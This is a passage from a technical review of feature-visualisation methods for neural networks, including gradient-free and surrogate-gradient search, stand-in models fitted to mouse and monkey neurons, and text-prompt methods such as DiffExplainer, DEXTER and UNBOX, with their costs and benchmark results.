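Twenty-five people then tried to choose the category of each invariant image from 12 options. Images from the adversarially trained ResNet50 were easier to recognise than those from an ordinary one, but the difference shrank in deeper layers. Looking only at the most activating images would have missed this, because people recognised the adversarially trained network's most activating images about as well as photographs. The method also worked on ResNet18, VGG16 and a vision transformer. The transformer result extends gradient-free search beyond the convolutional networks in XDream's tests.

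Tausani and colleagues allowed each search up to 500 iterations, each scoring a whole generation of images. At 20 images per generation, the maximum would be 10,000 presentations, as many synthetic images as in a full run with a monkey. Finding the reference image takes another search. Their stopping rule also requires each unit's response to about 1.2 million photographs, which is practical to collect from a network but impossible from a brain. They name tests on living neurons as the next step.

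In such tests, an experimenter would need only the target's response to stretch the pixels, but would also have to record from an internal stage to stretch that stage. Tausani and colleagues got similar images using only a small sample of the units in a layer, which is encouraging because electrodes reach only a small fraction of the neurons in a brain area.

A gradient method could optimise both objectives on ResNet50, since distances and activations are differentiable. The gradient-free search is therefore used more as preparation for brain experiments than out of necessity.

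### Spiking and quantised networks

A *spiking network* is an artificial network whose units send brief pulses, as biological neurons do. Each unit adds up its inputs over time and fires when the total reaches a threshold. If the threshold is 1, raising the total from 0.90 to 0.95 still produces no spike, so the derivative of the output with respect to the total is zero.

The usual remedy is a *surrogate gradient*. The forward pass keeps the real threshold, but the backward pass replaces its derivative with that of a smooth curve. At a total of 0.90 the curve might have a slope of 0.25, so gradient ascent would increase the input and bring the unit closer to firing.

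A gradient search can visualise features in spiking neural networks if it uses an approximate gradient. *Advancing Spatio-Temporal Processing in Spiking Neural Networks through Adaptation* (2024) did this for four trained networks whose inputs were sequences of spikes instead of images. The search started from a random sequence and divided each gradient by its largest entry to keep the steps a similar size. After each step it removed negative values, because the real data contained none. The results don't show whether a population-based search would have found inputs that produced a stronger response.

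If a spiking network was converted from an ordinary one, the experimenter can also run gradient ascent on the original and then test the image on the spiking version. *Visual Explanations from Spiking Neural Networks using Interspike Intervals* (2021) examined both converted networks and networks trained with surrogate gradients, using heat maps of existing images. In the networks trained with surrogate gradients, the useful activity came mainly in the middle time steps. An ordinary network has no time steps, so an image found through it may miss features that depend on timing.

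Some spiking networks learn without gradients. *SpykeTorch* (2019) simulates networks that adjust their weights according to the timing of spikes. Its tools can reconstruct the visual features a network has learned, though according to the paper they don't work in every situation. An experimenter could still add a surrogate gradient for visualisation, since every step of the forward pass is known.

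*Quantised* networks store numbers with low precision to save memory and time. If only the weights are rounded, the activation still changes smoothly with the image and ordinary gradient ascent works. Rounding the activations, however, creates flat steps where the gradient is zero. A common solution, the *straight-through estimator*, treats the slope of the rounding function as 1 in the backward pass.

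An approximate gradient can be more useful than the true one, but it can also point the wrong way. Take an input x between 0 and 1 and a unit with activation

f(x) = 3r(x) − 2x

where r(x) is 0 below 0.5 and 1 from 0.5 upwards. At x = 0.2, f is −0.4 and the true slope is −2, so exact gradient ascent moves down to x = 0 and stops at an activation of 0. The straight-through estimator gives a slope of 3 − 2 = 1 and moves x upwards. At 0.6, the activation is 1.8. But the estimated slope is still 1, so the search continues to x = 1, where the activation has fallen to 1. The best value is 2, at x = 0.5.

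Keeping the best image found during the run solves part of this problem. A short population-based search from that image could then improve it, because the search compares images by their real activations and doesn't depend on the estimated gradient.

For a network that runs in ordinary software, approximate gradients are usually the first thing to try, and the lack of an exact derivative is a weak reason to choose population-based search. The case for population-based search is stronger when memory is short, because a backward pass through a spiking network that runs for 100 time steps normally needs stored results from all 100, and a forward-only search doesn't. Population-based search is also the more direct choice when the network runs on a chip that returns only its output spikes, since the experimenter can't run a backward pass there. But it can then visualise only the units whose spikes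 the chip returns.

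## Other ways to work without the target's gradients

When a target gives no gradients, an experimenter can use the gradients of a stand-in model instead of population-based search. Another option is to describe images in words and have a language model revise the description after each score.

### Fitting a stand-in model

The experimenter can fit a stand-in model by showing the target a fixed set of images, recording its responses and training a network to predict them. The experimenter then runs gradient ascent on this network and returns to the target only to test the finished images.

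In *Inception loops discover what excites neurons most using deep predictive models*, Walker, Sinz and colleagues (2019) modelled neurons in the primary visual cortex of five mice. On the first day, each mouse saw 5,000 ImageNet photographs once and another 100 ten times each, all in greyscale, while a microscope recorded more than 2,000 neurons at once. They then trained a network overnight to predict every neuron's response. The network had three convolutional layers shared across all the neurons and a small separate readout for each one. It also accounted for the mouse's eye position, pupil size and running speed.

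The responses are noisy, so even a perfect model couldn't predict them exactly. To estimate the best achievable result, Walker and colleagues used a neuron's average response to nine presentations of an image to predict its response to the tenth. Their network reached 77.8% of that estimate.

They ran gradient ascent from random noise for 150 neurons in each mouse, then showed the resulting images to the same neurons on later days. The table compares the neurons' responses to these images with their responses to other images. A Gabor patch, the textbook stimulus for this brain area, is a patch of stripes that fades at the edges.

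| Compared with | Neurons | Synthetic image stronger | Significantly stronger | Significantly weaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image from a simpler, linear model | 750 | 569 | 228 | 10 |
| Best Gabor patch | 150 | 131 | 93 | 2 |
| Best photograph, masked to the same size | 150 | 114 | 52 | 11 |
| The same photograph, unmasked | 150 | 102 | 62 | 11 |

This result is good evidence that gradient ascent on a stand-in can find images that strongly excite real neurons. The comparison with photographs is less demanding than it looks, because the photographs were also chosen from 5,000 new ones using the stand-in's rankings. If those rankings were wrong, the best photograph may have been missed.

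The stand-in's predictions for the synthetic images had an average correlation of 0.68 with the neurons' responses. That is high for single presentations, but it would be no lower if the stand-in had overestimated every response by the same factor. The sample was also favourable, because Walker and colleagues chose neurons with reliable responses that both models predicted well, and gave priority to those for which the full network most outperformed the linear model.

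In *Neural Population Control via Deep Image Synthesis*, Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019) used a deep network model of the monkey visual system to design images for macaque V4, a middle stage of visual processing. They aimed to push a single recording site above its highest natural firing rate, and to control every site in a group of 5 to 40 separately. They report that their images raised firing at the targeted sites beyond naturally occurring levels, and describe their control of whole groups as unprecedented but "not yet perfect".

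The second aim illustrates another advantage of a stand-in model. Once the model is fitted, an experimenter can change the objective and rerun gradient ascent without recording more responses. A direct search on the neurons would need a new set of presentations for each objective.

Later studies have used stand-in models to investigate other questions. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* again recorded responses to 5,100 photographs, but used the fitted model to study which changes to an image leave a neuron's response the same. *Integrative characterization of the topography of V4 neural codes using deep learning* (2025) ran its experiments on a "digital twin" of macaque V4, a model fitted to recordings from three monkeys.

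### How many units make fitting worthwhile

An experimenter pays for fitting once, whereas a direct search has a cost for every unit. If F is the cost of fitting, g the cost of one gradient run on the stand-in, S the cost of one direct search and N the number of units, fitting is cheaper when

F + gN < SN, or N > F / (S − g)

If we measure a brain experiment by its number of presentations, g is zero. (Both methods need a few more presentations to test the final image.) Walker and colleagues used 6,000 presentations for fitting, including repeats. If each direct search takes 3,000, the two methods need the same number for two neurons, and fitting needs fewer for three or more. If a search takes 1,000, fitting needs fewer for seven or more neurons. If it takes 10,000, fitting needs fewer even for one.

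A separate search of 3,000 presentations for each of the 150 neurons in one mouse would take 450,000 presentations, 75 times as many as fitting. At this experiment's average pace of 0.9 seconds per image, including the gap, the searches would take about 112 hours and fitting 90 minutes.

This calculation assumes that the model predicts every neuron well enough. If it did so for only one neuron in ten, the experimenter would need to record about 20 neurons before fitting the model took fewer presentations per usable image than direct searches of 3,000 presentations each. Recording that many is easy with a microscope that records thousands of neurons, but not with an electrode that records one. The experimenter also has to find the same neurons again after training the model, whereas a direct search can finish in one session.

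The calculation also assumes that each search finds images for only one neuron. If the neurons are recorded simultaneously, an archive search could score every image for all of them, as it does for a classifier's categories. It would then take more neurons for fitting to become more efficient than searching.

For a target that runs on a computer, F includes the computation for training the stand-in. Suppose training takes as much computation as a million forward passes of the target, a direct search takes 10,000 passes per unit, and a gradient run on the stand-in takes the equivalent of 1,500 per unit. Fitting a stand-in then takes less computation overall than direct search if there are at least 118 units to visualise. A stand-in fitted only to a classifier's output probabilities can replace only the classifier's outputs, because the stand-in's hidden units need not match the classifier's.

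### Images that exploit the stand-in's errors

Gradient ascent on a stand-in model maximises the predicted response, which is the true response plus the model's error, so the search favours images whose response the model overestimates. Suppose 1,000 images would all produce a response of 10, and the model's errors are random with a standard deviation of 2. The highest prediction will typically be about 16.5, although the true response to that image is 10.

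Gradient ascent can make this worse, because it can produce images far from the photographs used to fit the model, where fitting hasn't corrected the model's errors. Walker and colleagues acknowledge that deep networks don't necessarily generalise beyond the kind of images they were trained on, so they tested the images they generated on the neurons.

They also trained four copies of the network from different random weights and averaged their gradients. If the four copies' errors were independent, averaging would halve the errors' standard deviation, and the best prediction in the example would fall to about 13.2. Averaging doesn't remove errors that all four copies share, such as those caused by a gap in the photographs.

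A direct search doesn't have this problem because every score comes from the target itself, although noise can still inflate a score. An experimenter could combine the two methods by starting a short population-based search from the stand-in's image. If the search uses an image generator, the experimenter would first need to find a code that reproduces that image.

Walker and colleagues showed that a stand-in can work, but they didn't compare their images with those from a population-based search on the same neurons, so their experiment doesn't show which method finds the stronger image. A fair test would give both methods the same total number of presentations, including those used to fit the stand-in.

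### Searching over text with gradients

A text-to-image model can also serve as the image generator, with a written prompt replacing the image code. In *Diffexplainer*, Pennisi, Bellitto and colleagues (2024) ran gradient ascent through a classifier and a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a picture step by step. The search changes a "soft prompt", a list of numbers in the form the diffusion model uses for words. Each step of the ascent starts from new noise so that the prompt works for many pictures.

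For the "bee" category, DiffExplainer produced pictures of flowers without bees, which suggests that the classifier relies partly on the flowers. In a user study, 100 computer science students looked at photographs with the features important to a classifier highlighted, and rated from 1 to 5 how closely synthetic images resembled those features. DiffExplainer's images averaged 3.08, compared with 2.40 for an older method, feature attack. DiffExplainer's main technical weakness is that some starting points lead to poor local maxima and unclear pictures.

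A soft prompt doesn't have to correspond to real words, so a person can't read it. *DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) solves this by having the language model BERT fill in the blanks in a sentence such as "a picture of a … with … and …". The search changes 768 numbers that influence BERT's choice of words. An approximation makes this choice differentiable, so the gradient can pass from the classifier through the diffusion model and BERT.

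The gradient was often too small to guide the search after passing through all these networks. DEXTER therefore has a second objective that encourages BERT to repeat words that have worked well. For prompts with several words, the classifier assigned an average of 75.4 out of 100 images to the intended category with this objective, compared with 11.8 without it. White-box access thus doesn't guarantee a useful gradient when the path from the target to the prompt is long.

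### UNBOX step by step

UNBOX keeps the search over text but removes the gradients. Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues (2026), in *UNBOX*, designed it for classifiers that return only probabilities. It starts with the prompt "a picture of a random object" and repeats these steps:

1. A diffusion model, FLUX.1-schnell, draws one image from the prompt.
2. The classifier returns the probability of the target category for that image.
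3. The program compares this probability with a running average of earlier ones. A difference of more than 0.0001 counts as a rise or a fall. It also calculates how far the probability is below 0.01.
4. The program turns these two results into a short message by looking up ready-made sentences. The message may recommend small adjustments, for example, or a completely different subject.
5. A language model, the feedback agent, reads the prompt and the message and suggests changes.
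6. The updater agent, the same language model with different instructions, applies the changes and returns a prompt of no more than 20 words.

Neither agent is given the name of the target category. The search stops after 1,000 steps, or earlier if the classifier assigns ten images in a row to the category.

UNBOX also has a memory, which saves any prompt that reaches a probability of 0.01. The program then tests each meaningful word in that prompt by generating an image from the word alone. It keeps the five words with the highest probabilities as the final description of the category. The feedback agent receives these words, the best prompts, and the last ten prompts with the suggestions made for them. On ten categories, adding this memory raised the score for matching category names from 0.50 to 0.90.

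UNBOX refines a single prompt, producing one new version at a time, so it isn't a population-based search. The new prompt replaces the old one even if it scores lower. The memory lets the agents return to earlier ideas, but the program doesn't select or recombine parents from it.

The method depends on small changes in probability, so the agents would have no guidance at the start if the interface rounded probabilities to two decimal places.

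### What UNBOX costs

Each UNBOX step takes about 15 seconds on two H100 graphics processors, so a run of 1,000 steps takes about 4.2 hours, or 8.3 processor-hours. The shortest possible run, with ten steps, takes two and a half minutes. DEXTER needs about ten minutes per category on three H100s, or half a processor-hour, so UNBOX uses less processor time only if it stops within 60 steps.

Almost all this time is spent running the language model and the diffusion model rather than the target. A whole DiagonalCMA run on a small network takes seconds.

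UNBOX looks better when the classifier accepts only a limited number of images. It uses up to 1,000 for the main search, plus one for each word it tests separately, while the population-based searches described earlier used 3,000 to 10,000. It may suit a classifier with a high price per image, but we don't know whether it finds images with higher probabilities, because Carnemolla and colleagues compare it with other ways of describing a classifier in words, not with XDream or CMA-ES.

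### Is it competitive with white-box methods?

Carnemolla and colleagues tested UNBOX on 30 ImageNet categories with two classifiers, ResNet50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16. They compared the five words UNBOX gave for each category with the category's name, with common words in captions of its training photographs, and with its validation photographs. CLIPDissect and WWW, two of the methods in the table, use the network's weights and a set of photographs to label individual units with words. Each cell gives the ResNet50 score first, then the ViT-B/16 score.

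| Method | Access | Category names | Training captions | Validation photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPDissect | Weights and photographs | 0.77 / 0.27 | 0.73 / 0.30 | 0.85 / 0.36 |
| WWW | Weights and photographs | 0.60 / 0.40 | 0.43 / 0.27 | 0.66 / 0.63 |
| DEXTER | Weights | 0.47 / 0.34 | 0.49 / 0.34 | 0.42 / 0.36 |
| UNBOX | Probabilities only | 0.64 / 0.49 | 0.63 / 0.45 | 0.56 / 0.43 |
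| Random words | None | 0.03 / 0.03 | 0.03 / 0.03 | 0.03 / 0.03 |

These scores are probably proportions of correct matches, although the paper calls them similarities. The paper describes one as an accuracy, and random words score 0.03, which is what guessing among 30 categories would give.

If so, UNBOX's lead of 0.04 over WWW on ResNet50's category names is about one category out of 30, and UNBOX's score had a standard deviation of 0.09 over three runs. CLIPDissect did better than UNBOX on all three ResNet50 tests. On the transformer, UNBOX scored highest on the two text tests but was well behind WWW on the photographs. UNBOX's claim to be competitive is therefore fair for these tests, but whether it can match or surpass white-box methods depends on the classifier and the measure.

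CLIPDissect and WWW normally label single units, so Carnemolla and colleagues also had to adapt them for the comparison. They combined the labels of four hidden units and the output to describe each category. Combining the labels differently might have changed the ranking.

Another problem is that words score well for fitting the category, while the purpose is to find out what the classifier uses. For the transformer's "space bar" category, UNBOX found general typing scenes. If the classifier relies on such scenes, this description is correct but may score low. Carnemolla and colleagues make this point, but it also means that a low score could result from either a biased classifier or a failed search.

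The tests on Waterbirds and CelebA have a more practical purpose, which is to use UNBOX's output to train a new classifier. In Waterbirds, most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land, so a classifier can learn to look at the background. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the task is to recognise blond hair, and few of the blond people are men. UNBOX finds words for each category, and CLIP uses them to sort the training images into groups. The researchers then train the new classifier with a method that prioritises the group with the most errors. The table shows the accuracy for the worst group.

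| How the groups were found | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| No groups, ordinary training | 62.6% | 47.7% |
| Correct group labels | 89.9% | 90.0% |
| DEXTER | 90.5% | 91.3% |
| UNBOX | 88.6% | 90.0% |

UNBOX performs nearly as well as DEXTER and training with the correct labels. This is good evidence that its words help find a known kind of bias. But the words needn't be very precise, since "water" and "branch" are enough to separate most backgrounds, and CLIP and the new training method account for much of the result. In these tests, UNBOX also started with a hint, such as "a picture of a bird", and used another model to describe the images it generated. Retraining requires the training images, so only the search for words works with a black box.

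The UNBOX paper lists human validation among its contributions but reports no human study. The *DEXTER* paper has stronger evidence, from a study of 100 participants. Participants saw a match in meaning or context between the generated images and the parts of photographs that mattered to the classifier more often with DEXTER than with DiffExplainer. DiffExplainer did better on shape, texture and colour. Participants also rated DEXTER's written reports on bias 4.01 out of 5 on average.

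### How much the language and image models already know

The UNBOX paper calls the method "data-free" because it doesn't need the classifier's training data. But the diffusion model and the language model were trained on very large collections of images and text, so they already encode what a lion looks like and that sleds, huskies and snow often occur together. This information makes the search practical, because nearly every prompt produces a sensible picture. It can also add things to a description that usually go with a category, whether or not the classifier uses them.

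The DEXTER paper gives some idea of how much this knowledge contributes by comparing DEXTER's prompts with prompts that contain only the category's name, across 30 categories. In 15 of them, the classifier's most important features belong to the object itself, and in the rest they are spurious, meaning they come from something else, such as the background.

| Prompt | Object features | Spurious features | All 30 categories |
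|---|---|---|---|
| Category name only | 86.4 | 43.1 | 64.7 |
| Description by ChatGPT | 78.5 | 41.2 | 59.9 |
| DEXTER | 87.9 | 63.0 | 75.4 |

The search added about 20 points to what the diffusion model achieved from the name alone for categories with spurious features, but only 1.5 points for categories with object features. This suggests the search contributes most when the classifier relies on something other than the object, which is also when its findings are most useful. The results varied greatly between categories, with standard deviations of 31 to 39 points for spurious features, so the 20-point estimate is uncertain.

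UNBOX doesn't start with the category's name, so its descriptions must depend partly on the classifier's probabilities. But once dogs and snow raise the probability, the language model may guess "dog sled" and add words that usually go with it. The comparison with random words can't detect this. A better control would give the same language model the category's name and ask for five words without access to the classifier. If those words scored as high as UNBOX's, the tests would show that UNBOX can identify a category, but not that it reveals how the classifier recognises it.

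A search over text is also limited to features that words can describe. UNBOX did poorly on "howler monkey", which Carnemolla and colleagues attribute to subtle textures and shapes in the foliage behind the animals. A search over image codes can change such details directly, without naming them.

Pennisi and colleagues found that for "bee", Nguyen and colleagues' older generator kept producing bees even though flowers were enough for the classifier. A text-to-image model covers a much wider range of subjects, but it can also add details unrelated to the target.
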